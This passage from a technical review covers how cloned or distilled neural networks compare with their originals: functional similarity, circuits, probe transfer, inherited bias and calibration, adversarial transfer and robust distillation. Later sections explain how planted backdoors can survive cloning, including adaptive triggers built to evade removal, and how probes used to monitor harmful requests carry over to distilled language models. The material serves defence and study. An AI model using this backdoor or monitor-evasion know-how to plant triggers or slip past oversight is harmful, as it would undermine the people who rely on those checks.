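A successful stitch doesn't even show that the two networks respond to the same features of the input. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the linear layer between them on colour patches, assigning each colour to a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

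This works because the colour network's activations form ten separate clusters, one for each colour. The linear layer only has to move the red cluster to where the digit network represents zeros, the green cluster to where it represents ones, and so on. Smith and colleagues got the same result when they replaced the colour network's activations with ten clusters of random numbers.

This test was unusual because the stitched network did a different task from the digit network, but a more ordinary test gave the same result. The researchers used images in which each digit had its own background colour, so a network could identify the digit by either colour or shape. They could stitch a front half trained to use colour to a back half trained to use shape without losing accuracy.

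Task loss matching causes some of these problems. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this method often rates a layer as more similar to a different layer of the same network than to itself. Unlike direct matching, it lets the linear layer produce activations that the back half would never normally receive but that happen to give good answers.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test than ordinary stitching. They adjust an image of random noise until it produces nearly the same activations in the front network as a real photograph. They train the linear layer on such images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and then test it on real photographs. If the second network relies on features that the front network ignores, it responds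 differently to the adjusted image and the photograph, and the stitch fails. The test showed larger differences than ordinary stitching did between networks trained to resist adversarial examples and networks without that training.

CKA and stitching can also give conflicting results. In one comparison by Bansal and colleagues, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while stitching never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the linear layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, whereas separately trained networks of a similar design averaged 0.92. The two measures are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the quantity CKA is based on.

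### Looking for the same circuits

To find out how a network does a task, researchers have to change its internals and measure the effect on its output. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the network's performance on the task. In a language model, these components are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks. One test, called ablation, replaces a component's activations with averages that carry no information about the current input. If performance drops, the component was contributing to the task.

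*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the twelve-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer clone, DistilGPT-2. The models had to continue a series of numbers hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers measured how far the logit of the correct next number exceeded that of the last number shown. This gap was 6.11 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT-2. The table shows how much of the gap disappeared when they ablated the main attention heads.

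| What the head does | Base network | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the number to be increased | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No counterpart found |

The clone depends more heavily than the base network on each of the three heads it has kept. Haskins and Adams conclude that the clone is less robust, because the base network has other heads that can partly take over. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the clone's gap was smaller before ablation. Ablating the second head in the table reduces the gap by about 2.5 logits in the base network and about 2.7 in the clone. The clone also has half as many layers, so its computation is divided among fewer components.

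Some feed-forward blocks changed too. One block in the clone resembles two consecutive blocks in the base network, which suggests that it performs the functions of both. Another block in the base network slightly pushes the output towards incorrectly repeating the last number, and it has no clear counterpart in the clone.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines two other circuits in the same pair of models. One completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The base network was right 94.0% of the time and the clone 87.3%. An attention head in the clone focused on almost the same words as the base network's main comparison head (average correlation 0.945). The researchers did not check whether every step of the circuit had survived.

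The other circuit completes sentences like "Mary and John met at the café, and John handed a book to", where the answer is Mary. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, worse than guessing between the two names. The researchers suggest that the clone may tend to choose the name that appears twice, though they did not test this. In the base network, several heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Some heads in the clone had similar attention patterns, but none copied the name.

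General similarity measures barely reflected this failure. On short children's stories, the average CKA between corresponding layers was 0.92. Haskins and Adams designed a score that also accounts for how much each component matters to the task, but the two models still scored 0.92 out of 1 on the Mary and John task, which the clone can't do. The score counts a pair of components as matching in importance when neither contributes anything, so many irrelevant components can hide the loss of a few essential ones.

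### Did the clone learn these mechanisms or start with them?

DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2, then trained it on GPT-2's outputs and on ordinary text. The copied layers matter for interpreting the heads that survived. Haskins and Adams matched head 4 of layer 4 in the base network with head 4 of layer 2 in the clone, head 11 of layer 7 with head 11 of layer 3, and head 1 of layer 9 with head 1 of layer 4. The last pair is also the one Faumi and Sumanathilaka found for comparing years.

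Each layer has twelve heads, so three head numbers would all match by chance only about once in 1,700 times. The clone most likely had these heads from the start and kept them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead say the clone moved the mechanism into an earlier layer, and suggest that circuits survive if they fit into fewer layers. Two circuits in one pair of models are too little evidence to decide between these explanations, and neither study shows what a clone with its own starting weights would learn from outputs alone.

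In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tested this more directly. Their base network was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the clone started as a separate pretrained model with 1 billion. The task was to remember which object was in which box. They paired attention heads across the two models whose ablation had similar effects on accuracy, then trained the clone's heads in several ways. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the paired heads' importance.

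| What the clone was trained to match | Accuracy | CKA of paired heads | Agreement on importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Answers | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.45 | Not reported |
| Answers and paired heads | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Training on the answers alone made the clone more accurate but hardly changed how similar its heads were to the base network's. The high CKA in the last row is unsurprising, since the clone was trained directly to increase it. The agreement on importance is better evidence that part of the mechanism was transferred, because it comes from intervening on the heads. But this agreement was far from complete. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 0.58.

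Distillation can also add mechanisms to the model it trains. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared distilled reasoning models with the pretrained models they started from. They used a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features to describe the activations of both models. The distilled models had features for noticing mistakes and checking answers that the pretrained models seemed to lack. But crosscoders often produce false positives, which are features that appear to belong to one model but represent concepts both share (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026). The comparison also left out the base network that generated the training data, so it can't show whether these features work the same way there.

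### Does matching activations guarantee the same computation?

Training on activations gives a much stronger reason to expect the same mechanism. If the clone has the same design as the base network, matching every neuron on enough varied inputs determines the clone's weights, and therefore its whole computation.

The guarantee weakens if the training inputs leave some behaviour untested. Suppose a neuron in the base network detects the shape of a 3, and every 3 in the training images, but no other digit, has a green background. A neuron in the clone can match it perfectly on these images by detecting green. The two neurons will differ only on images that break the pattern, such as a 3 on red or a 7 on green.

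It also weakens if the copier matches only some of the layers. If the loss covers every layer, the clone in this example must also reproduce the earlier neurons that detect edges and curves, so it is less likely to rely on colour. If the loss covers only a late layer, the clone can reach the same activations through different computations. If the loss compares whole layers instead of individual components, those components can still differ, as the small effect of whole-layer matching in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment shows.

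A copier who has matched activations can check the result by ablating corresponding components in both networks and comparing the effects. The factual neurons in Low-Rank Clone, described earlier, passed a test of this kind. The check should include inputs unlike the training data, where a difference in mechanism is most likely to show.

### Moving a probe to a clone

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, for example to detect harmful requests. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight is tied to a particular neuron. It works on another model only if the relevant information lies in nearly the same direction in both models' activations.

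Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on text from its reasoning model, R1. He trained probes on the original Qwen and Llama models to separate harmless requests like "How can I kill a Python process?" from harmful ones like "How can I kill a person?", then applied them unchanged to the distilled versions. The probes' AUC, the probability that a harmful request gets a higher score than a harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.010.

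The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by about 31° to 35°. A probe can still work after a rotation of this size. If the direction rotates by 30° and nothing else changes, the gap between the two groups' average scores shrinks to about 87% of its original size (cos 30°). This does not necessarily change the order of the scores much.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a model's probes after fine-tuning it, but it doesn't show that a probe can move from a base network to its clone. The base network was R1, while the probes came from the models that the clones started as. The clones' weights were close to those of their starting models, so their activations still used nearly the same coordinates.

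Separately trained models have no such common coordinates, and their layers often have different widths. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead describes each input by the angles between its activations and those for a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples. Every model processes the same examples, so the list of angles always has the same length and order, and a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another model's without new labels.

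The results varied by task. A probe that predicted the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had an AUC of 0.962 on the original model and 0.959 after transfer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe trained on the second model worked well, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the second model lacks the information.

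Whether a probe or a finding about a circuit carries over to the clone therefore depends on how the clone was made. If the weights were copied or recovered exactly, both carry over after adjusting for any reordering and rescaling of the neurons. If the clone began with the base network's layers, or matched its activations neuron by neuron, the corresponding position in the clone is a sensible place to look first. If the clone had its own starting weights and learned from the base network's outputs, there is no reason to expect the original probe to work, and it is safer to train a new one. Tsatsos notes that this takes only a few hundred labelled examples, though it requires access to the clone's activations.

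Even if the probe transfers well, the monitor's alarm threshold needs to be checked on the clone. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in the clone is higher by the same amount. But a monitor with a fixed threshold would then flag many more harmless requests, and its operator would have to choose a new threshold using examples run through the clone.

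## Does the clone repeat the base network's mistakes and weaknesses?

A clone repeats some of the base network's mistakes, but much less reliably than it copies correct answers. It tends to fail on the same adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network go wrong. Resistance to adversarial examples sometimes passes to a clone by itself, but the clone usually has to be trained for it.

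### Ordinary mistakes

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) cloned three CIFAR-10 classifiers by training on the hard labels the classifiers gave to 45,000 of the dataset's training images. Each clone had the same design as its base network. The table, calculated from the accuracy and agreement rates they report, shows how often the clones repeated the base networks' answers on test images.

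| Base network | Accuracy | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.8% | 94.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 70.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet | 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% | 39.2% |

On the remaining images that the base network got wrong, the clone gave a different wrong answer. Both ResNet-34 clones started from weights trained on ImageNet. This probably explains why one of them corrected so many mistakes, since its base network did not start from such weights.

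Some of the repeated mistakes would probably have occurred without copying, because networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same difficult images. The independently trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in the first section disagreed rarely enough that they could have shared up to about half their mistakes.

The training images also affect how many of the base network's mistakes a clone repeats. The base networks had learned from CIFAR-10, so they probably labelled most of its training images correctly and gave the clones few mistakes to copy. An 18-layer clone of SimpleNet repeated 23% of SimpleNet's mistakes when trained on those images and 43% when trained on CINIC-10, a harder set with the same classes, although the clone trained on CINIC-10 also made more mistakes overall.

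Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that more accurate base networks are easier to copy. Busbridge and colleagues found the opposite for language models, but they compared whole probability distributions, and many of their clones were much smaller than the base network.

### Habits that nobody trained the clone to copy

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether clones also pick up less obvious properties. It compared each clone with an independent network of the same design that learned from the correct labels alone. The clones were trained by matching softened probabilities, by matching a middle layer with a FitNets hint, or by a contrastive method. The contrastive method makes the clone's late-layer activations for an image resemble the base network's for that image and differ from the base network's for images of other classes.

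One experiment used a 50-layer base network trained on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colours. It gave the same answer to a photograph and a recoloured version 92.5% of the time, while an independent 18-layer network did so 71.3% of the time. A clone that learned from the base network's probabilities scored 82.1%, though its training included no recoloured images. A clone of a base network without the colour training scored only 74.0%, so most of the first clone's improvement over the independent network came from its base network's colour training. Cloning with the middle-layer hint transferred almost none of this tolerance to colour changes.

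For each of 5,000 test images, they also mapped which parts of the image each network relied on. The clones' maps resembled the base network's more often than the independent networks' maps did.

Another test used images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The base network chose the shape in 81% of its correct decisions, and the independent network did so in 21%. A clone trained with a heavy weight on the base network's probabilities did so in 50%. This clone also copied the base network's weakness on ordinary photographs, with its accuracy falling from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the base network's 60.2%.

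Ojha and colleagues explain these results in terms of the position of the decision boundary. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, whereas the base network's outputs also show how far the input is from it. Suppose a base network computes 2x − 3 and answers "yes" when the result is positive. Its labels at x = 1 and x = 2 are "no" and "yes", which fit any boundary between those points. Its outputs there are −1 and 1, which fit only one straight line, and that line crosses zero at x = 1.5.

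A deep network's decision boundary is harder to work out from its outputs, but the researchers found a similar effect. They trained a digit classifier on grey, coloured and photographic backgrounds, then cloned it using only grey digits. On coloured digits, an independent network was 72.9% accurate, while a clone trained on probabilities was 91.8% accurate. The overlap between the clone's decision regions and the base network's was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the independent network.

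### Unequal treatment of groups

The same mechanism can transfer a bias. Ojha and colleagues trained a base network to classify gender using 4,000 faces from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The clone's training images included the seventh group, and a network trained on those images without distillation was about equally accurate for all seven groups. Distillation raised the clone's overall accuracy but helped the seventh group less, so the clone was less accurate for that group than for the others.

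A clone can also inherit a bias against classes with few training examples. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) describes a base network trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Over a batch of images, its probabilities added up to 27.9 for the common classes, 19.3 for the middle group and 16.8 for the rare classes. A clone trained to match these probabilities learns the same bias toward common classes. The proposed remedy is to even out the three totals before the clone learns from the probabilities.

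Distillation can narrow or widen a gap between groups. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compares a base network and its clone on census records. The gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions narrowed slightly, from 0.180 to 0.176, while the largest gap between racial groups widened from 0.240 to 0.256. Racial groups needed only 20 people to be included, so changes this small could be chance.

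A clone may not fully inherit its base network's resistance to bias. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), smaller clones of networks trained to resist bias were more biased than the originals. Clones agreed more with the originals when the two were closer in size.

A clone's high overall fidelity gives little indication of which people it classifies differently from the base network. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, cloned classifiers of census data, then created thousands of variants of each clone by switching off a few random neurons. When predicting income, the variants closest to the original clone still agreed with the base network on most people. But some changed the prediction for 8–10% of people, and 20–74% of people got a different answer from at least one variant. Measures of racial fairness also varied. Each set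 of variants came from a single clone, so they may not represent what repeated cloning would produce.

A cloned language model can also predict text about as well as the base network but be less truthful. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that this can happen because the text used for distillation may contain few examples that test truthfulness or ethics. When they adjusted distilled GPT-2 models using pairs of good and bad answers, the models' preference for the good answers improved by 1.6–8.6%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. Since the models improved without being made larger, their small size can't fully explain the problem.

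### Confidence

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Copying the confidence of a well-calibrated base network doesn't make the clone well calibrated. Suppose the base network is 90% confident on a set of questions and gets 90% of them right. A weaker clone that copies this confidence but gets only 80% right is overconfident. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states more generally that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

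The problem may be worse for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that small errors in imitation lead the clone into situations that the base network would not have reached. A confidence estimate fitted to the base network may then be too high for the clone, because the clone can't handle everything the base network can. Researchers have hardly tested this.

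*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between a base network's calibration error and its clone's accuracy across 17 base networks.

### Why the same altered input fools both networks

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly in a direction that quickly raises the network's loss. If another network's loss rises in nearly the same direction, the same change can fool that network too.

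Suppose the input is two numbers, and the clone's loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second, while the base network's rises by 4 and 3. Among changes of length 0.1, (0.06, 0.08) raises the clone's loss the most, by 0.5. The same change raises the base network's loss by 0.48. If the base network's slopes were 4 and −3 instead, the change would leave its loss unchanged.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures this alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of slopes, which is 0.96 in the example. Networks with higher alignment had more similar adversarial examples. The attack's effect also depends on the size of the base network's slopes. If they were 0.4 and 0.3, the change would raise its loss by only 0.048, which might not be enough to alter its answer.

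Cloning tends to align the slopes because it makes the decision boundaries more alike, and because matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs is nearly the same as matching slopes, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. But separately trained networks also learn similar features from similar data, so adversarial examples often transfer between them without any cloning. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adds that some examples don't transfer because they exploit a narrow peak in one network's loss that the other network lacks.

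### How good must the clone be?

Early experiments showed that adversarial examples made on an imperfect clone often fool the original model too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples made on clones fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.2% and 88.9% of the time. One neural clone in the same study matched only 89.3% of its base network's labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could stand in for every type of model tested except decision trees.

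Jagielski and colleagues made almost exact clones by recovering networks' weights directly, and all the adversarial examples they made on the clones also fooled the originals. But successful transfer doesn't prove that a clone is faithful, so *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) recommends also measuring accuracy and fidelity.

To measure how much of the transfer comes from cloning, Ojha and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled the base network and tried them on clones and independent networks. ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, and the number in each network's name is its number of layers. The table shows how often the examples fooled each network.

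| Base network → clone | Independent network | Clone: probabilities | Clone: hint | Clone: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19 → VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| Vision transformer → ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |

Cloning increased transfer between convolutional networks, but most of that transfer occurred even without cloning. Cloning made almost no difference when the base network was a transformer, whose design is very different from the clone's.

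The clones had acquired weaknesses specific to their base network and were not simply more fragile than the independent networks. Adversarial examples made for an unrelated network fooled the clones about 70.6% of the time and the independent VGG-11 69.0% of the time. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes adversarial examples that tend to fool clones but not independently trained networks, which can help an owner recognise a stolen copy.

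General similarity scores are a less certain guide to whether adversarial attacks transfer between networks. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks using CKA. A model trained on their measurements predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy for some attack types, but the results varied across subsets of the data. The networks were not clones, and their average CKA scores were all between 0.32 and 0.57, so the study provides little evidence about very close copies.

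### Training a clone to be robust

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for small changes to the training images that make the network fail, then trains it to answer correctly on the changed images. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested whether a clone could gain this robustness from its base network.

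They first used ordinary distillation on unaltered images. They then introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which has the loss

L = α · T² · KL(q(x + δ), p(x)) + (1 − α) · L_classification(x)

Here p(x) is the base network's softened probabilities for the original image, and q(x + δ) is the clone's for the image altered by δ. T is the temperature, as before, and α sets the balance between copying and learning the correct labels. A search chooses δ, within a size limit, to maximize the clone's classification loss.

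Suppose the base network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The search finds an alteration to the photograph that changes the clone's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. Training then moves the clone's output for the altered photograph towards 0.9 and 0.1.

The table shows robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classified correctly after an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. All the clones used MobileNetV2, a small network design.

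| Base network | Base network's score | Clone: ordinary distillation | Clone: ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training (CIFAR-10) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-18, robust (CIFAR-10) | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| Large WideResNet, robust (CIFAR-10) | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| Large WideResNet, robust (CIFAR-100) | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |

A clone that never sees an altered image can therefore inherit robustness, but not reliably, because unaltered images test for it only indirectly. Ordinary training produces fragile networks anyway, so the clone in the top row could have scored zero without inheriting fragility from its base network, though it may well have inherited a vulnerability to the same particular alterations.

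Training the clone on the correct labels as well as the base network's outputs can make it less robust. In ordinary distillation from the robust ResNet-18, giving the labels a small weight by lowering α from 1 to 0.99 reduced the clone's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and lowering α to 0.95 reduced it to 9.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.9% to 91.6% over the same range, so the clone was learning to classify better in ways that adversarial changes could easily disrupt.

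ARD works mostly because its loss includes altered images chosen to fool the clone. Even a clone of the fragile ResNet-18 scored 44.6% when trained this way. Cloning the robust ResNet-18 instead raised the score by 5.6 points, to 50.2%. The clone's small architecture scored 46.9% with adversarial training and no base network.

The base network should receive the original image. When Goldblum and colleagues gave it the altered one, the clone became less accurate on both original and altered images. Adding an ordinary distillation term also sharply reduced robustness. Because it searches for alterations, ARD took about 41 hours, compared with 5 for ordinary distillation.

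### When a more robust base network makes a worse clone

Later methods changed the ARD loss, but the choice of base network can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) tested ARD and four successors with two robust base networks. Under a strong set of attacks, the five methods produced clones with accuracies of 38.4% to 43.9% from one base network and 48.7% to 52.7% from the other.

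Across a collection of public models, more robust base networks tended to produce less robust clones. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent relationship between the base network's design and the clone's robustness, which casts doubt on the usual explanation that a small clone can't match a powerful base network.

Lee and Chung trace the problem to images that a given design can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each design and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. They found 8,979 such images for a MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

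A powerful base network may classify some images confidently using features that the clone can't represent. Its soft labels are then almost hard labels, and the clone can match them only by memorising accidental details of each image, which an attacker can exploit. If the base network is uncertain about the images, the clone is under much less pressure to memorise them. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that can't use one of the relevant features.

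They also tested the explanation on real images by replacing up to 20% of a training set with unlearnable ones. Clones of a confident base network lost robustness as the share of unlearnable images grew, while clones of an uncertain one stayed robust. They therefore recommend choosing a base network by measuring its uncertainty on images that a single adversarially trained network of the clone's design fails to learn.

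The same effect may explain the weak results of ordinary distillation from Goldblum and colleagues' large networks. One clone had a robust accuracy of only 5.5%, but it classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.4% for its base network. The clone probably learned something close to the correct labels, because the base network was so confident on its training images.

A clone can also be robust on average but weak on some classes. *FERD* (2025) finds that the robustness of clones trained on synthetic images varies by class even when each class has the same number of images. It suggests generating more images of the weakest classes.

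Robustness can pass to stolen copies too. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) cloned image classifiers through queries and found that clones of adversarially trained networks resisted adversarial examples better than clones of ordinary ones. Adversarial training may also make a network easier to steal, since clones of the adversarially trained networks reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of the other clones with less than three quarters of the queries.

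## Do backdoors and ownership marks survive cloning?

A clone trained on ordinary inputs often does not inherit its base network's backdoor, because the trigger never appears in the training data. It can still inherit the backdoor if those inputs contain parts of the trigger, or if training copies the base network's neurons closely enough to reproduce it. Cloning also often erases the marks that owners hide in a network to recognise copies.

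### How a clone can rebuild a trigger it never saw

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, so that it classifies any sign with a yellow polygon on it as a stop sign. One of its neurons outputs ReLU(a + b − 0.5), where a is 1 if the image contains the polygon's shade of yellow, b is 1 if it contains the polygon's shape, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron adds 8 times its output to the stop-sign logit.

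| Image contains | Sum | Activation | Added to the stop-sign logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Polygon only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both (the trigger) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 |

If adding 4 never changes the classifier's answer but adding 12 does, all clean images get the right label, and nothing in those labels would lead a clone to learn this neuron. A clone trained on the logits can learn that yellow and polygons each make "stop sign" a little more likely, which is part of the backdoor. If the clone also matches the neuron's sum, the first three rows give three equations, which determine both weights and the bias, and the 8 can be worked out from the logits. The clone then has the whole backdoor, even though it was never trained on a triggered image.

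In real networks, a backdoor can partly survive cloning. When Xu and colleagues matched all activations equally on clean images, the average attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works) fell from about 89% in the original networks to 36% in the copies.

### Matching only the neurons that matter

MEDIC, the method of Xu and colleagues, avoids copying the backdoor by concentrating on the neurons that matter for each clean image. It replaces the 1/m in the cloning loss described earlier with a separate weight for every neuron and image. To find these weights, the copier runs the base network on a clean image and takes three steps:

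1. **Measure how unusual each activation is.** This is the distance between the activation aᵢ and its average μᵢ, in standard deviations. A softmax over all the neurons turns these distances into shares: u = softmax(τ|a − μ|/σ).
2. **Measure how much each activation affects the result.** The slope gᵢ is how fast the classification loss changes with aᵢ, multiplied by σᵢ so that neurons with different ranges are comparable. A second softmax gives v = softmax(τ|g|).
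3. **Combine the two.** The weight is their geometric mean, wᵢ = √(uᵢvᵢ), which is large only if both numbers are fairly large.

Xu and colleagues call τ a temperature, but τ multiplies the scores, whereas the temperature in distillation divides them. A higher τ therefore concentrates the weight on fewer neurons. At τ = 0, every neuron gets a weight of 1/m, as in the plain cloning loss.

The table applies this to three neurons in the traffic-sign classifier, for a clean image of a right-turn sign. The first neuron responds to the arrow, the second to the background, and the third to the trigger.

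| Neuron | Distance from average | Slope | u (τ = 1) | v (τ = 1) | Weight (τ = 1) | Weight (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 3 | 2 | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.570 | 0.705 |
| Background | 3 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.005 |
| Trigger | 0 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.00003 |

The sign has no polygon on it, so the trigger neuron is at its usual value and gets almost no weight. With τ at 5, an error of one standard deviation adds 0.705 to the loss for the arrow neuron and 0.00003 for the trigger neuron. The clone's third neuron can therefore take whatever values help classify clean images. If someone later sticks a yellow polygon on the sign, the base network's trigger neuron jumps in value and changes the answer. The clone started from random weights, and almost nothing in its training pushed it towards the same response.

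Deleting suspicious neurons reduces accuracy when those neurons matter for both the trigger and some clean images. MEDIC weights neurons separately for each image, so the clone copies a neuron's behaviour on the clean images where it matters and ignores it elsewhere.

The random starting weights help too. Xu and colleagues show this with a classifier that adds up two weighted features. Both features are positive for one class and negative for the other. The first is always at least 0.1 in size, and the second is at most 0.1. With weights of 1 and −0.8, the classifier is right on every clean input. A trigger that sets the second feature to 2 makes that feature contribute −1.6 to the sum, which turns every positive answer negative.

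On clean data, a positive second feature is evidence for the positive class, so training from zero gives it a positive weight and the trigger stops working. Fine-tuning starts at −0.8 and may stop before the weight has moved far enough to disable the trigger. The proof holds only if the cloning loss is a small enough part of the training loss, because it pulls the clone's weight back towards −0.8.

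### How well it removes backdoors

Xu and colleagues tested MEDIC on nine backdoors. Seven were in CIFAR-10 classifiers, which they cleaned with 5% of the training data (2,500 images), and two were in classifiers of driving images, which they cleaned with 0.5%. The table shows attack success rates before and after cleaning. In the "clean label" attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot.

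| Trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Warped image | 96.5% | 13.2% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Wave pattern | 94.5% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 1.5% |
| Clean label | 100.0% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| Polygon (driving) | 99.9% | 60.4% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| Photo filter (driving) | 100.0% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 17.8% |
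| Features of two classes | 79.3% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 7.1% |
| Designed to survive cloning | 98.5% | 94.9% | 58.5% | 4.3% |

The paper gives MEDIC's average as 8.5%, though the nine results in the table average 8.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning removed the patch and reflection backdoors about as well as MEDIC did, so MEDIC's advantage is with the backdoors that are harder to remove.

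A backdoor is harder to remove when the attacker randomly crops and resizes the training images, as the attackers in these tests did. Without that step, fine-tuning reduced the clean-label attack's success rate to 11.6% and MEDIC reduced it to 5.1%. More clean data also helps remove the backdoor. Against the attack trained with cropping and resizing, MEDIC reduced the success rate to 16.8% using 5% of CIFAR-10 and to 6.9% using 10%.

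The last two rows are adaptive attacks, designed to evade MEDIC. One builds its trigger from natural features of two existing classes, which a clone has to learn anyway. It mostly fails because those features are unimportant for the attacker's target class, so the clone doesn't learn to connect them with that class. The other chooses a trigger that strongly activates the important neurons. The clone copies those neurons, but from clean images it learns to connect them only to the correct answers.

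In a further test, the attacker trained the network to respond to clean and triggered images in similar ways, and MEDIC reduced the attack's success rate from 97.3% to 2.7%. These are good results, but MEDIC's designers also designed or chose the attacks, and a determined attacker might find a better one.

The copier also has to balance accuracy against safety. Increasing the weight on the cloning loss raised both accuracy and attack success, but increasing τ could then reduce attack success.

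### Cleaning with attention maps

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) weaken a backdoor by retraining the backdoored network. They first fine-tune a copy of it on clean images. They then train the original on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds strongly. With 5% of the clean data, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate to 37.4%.

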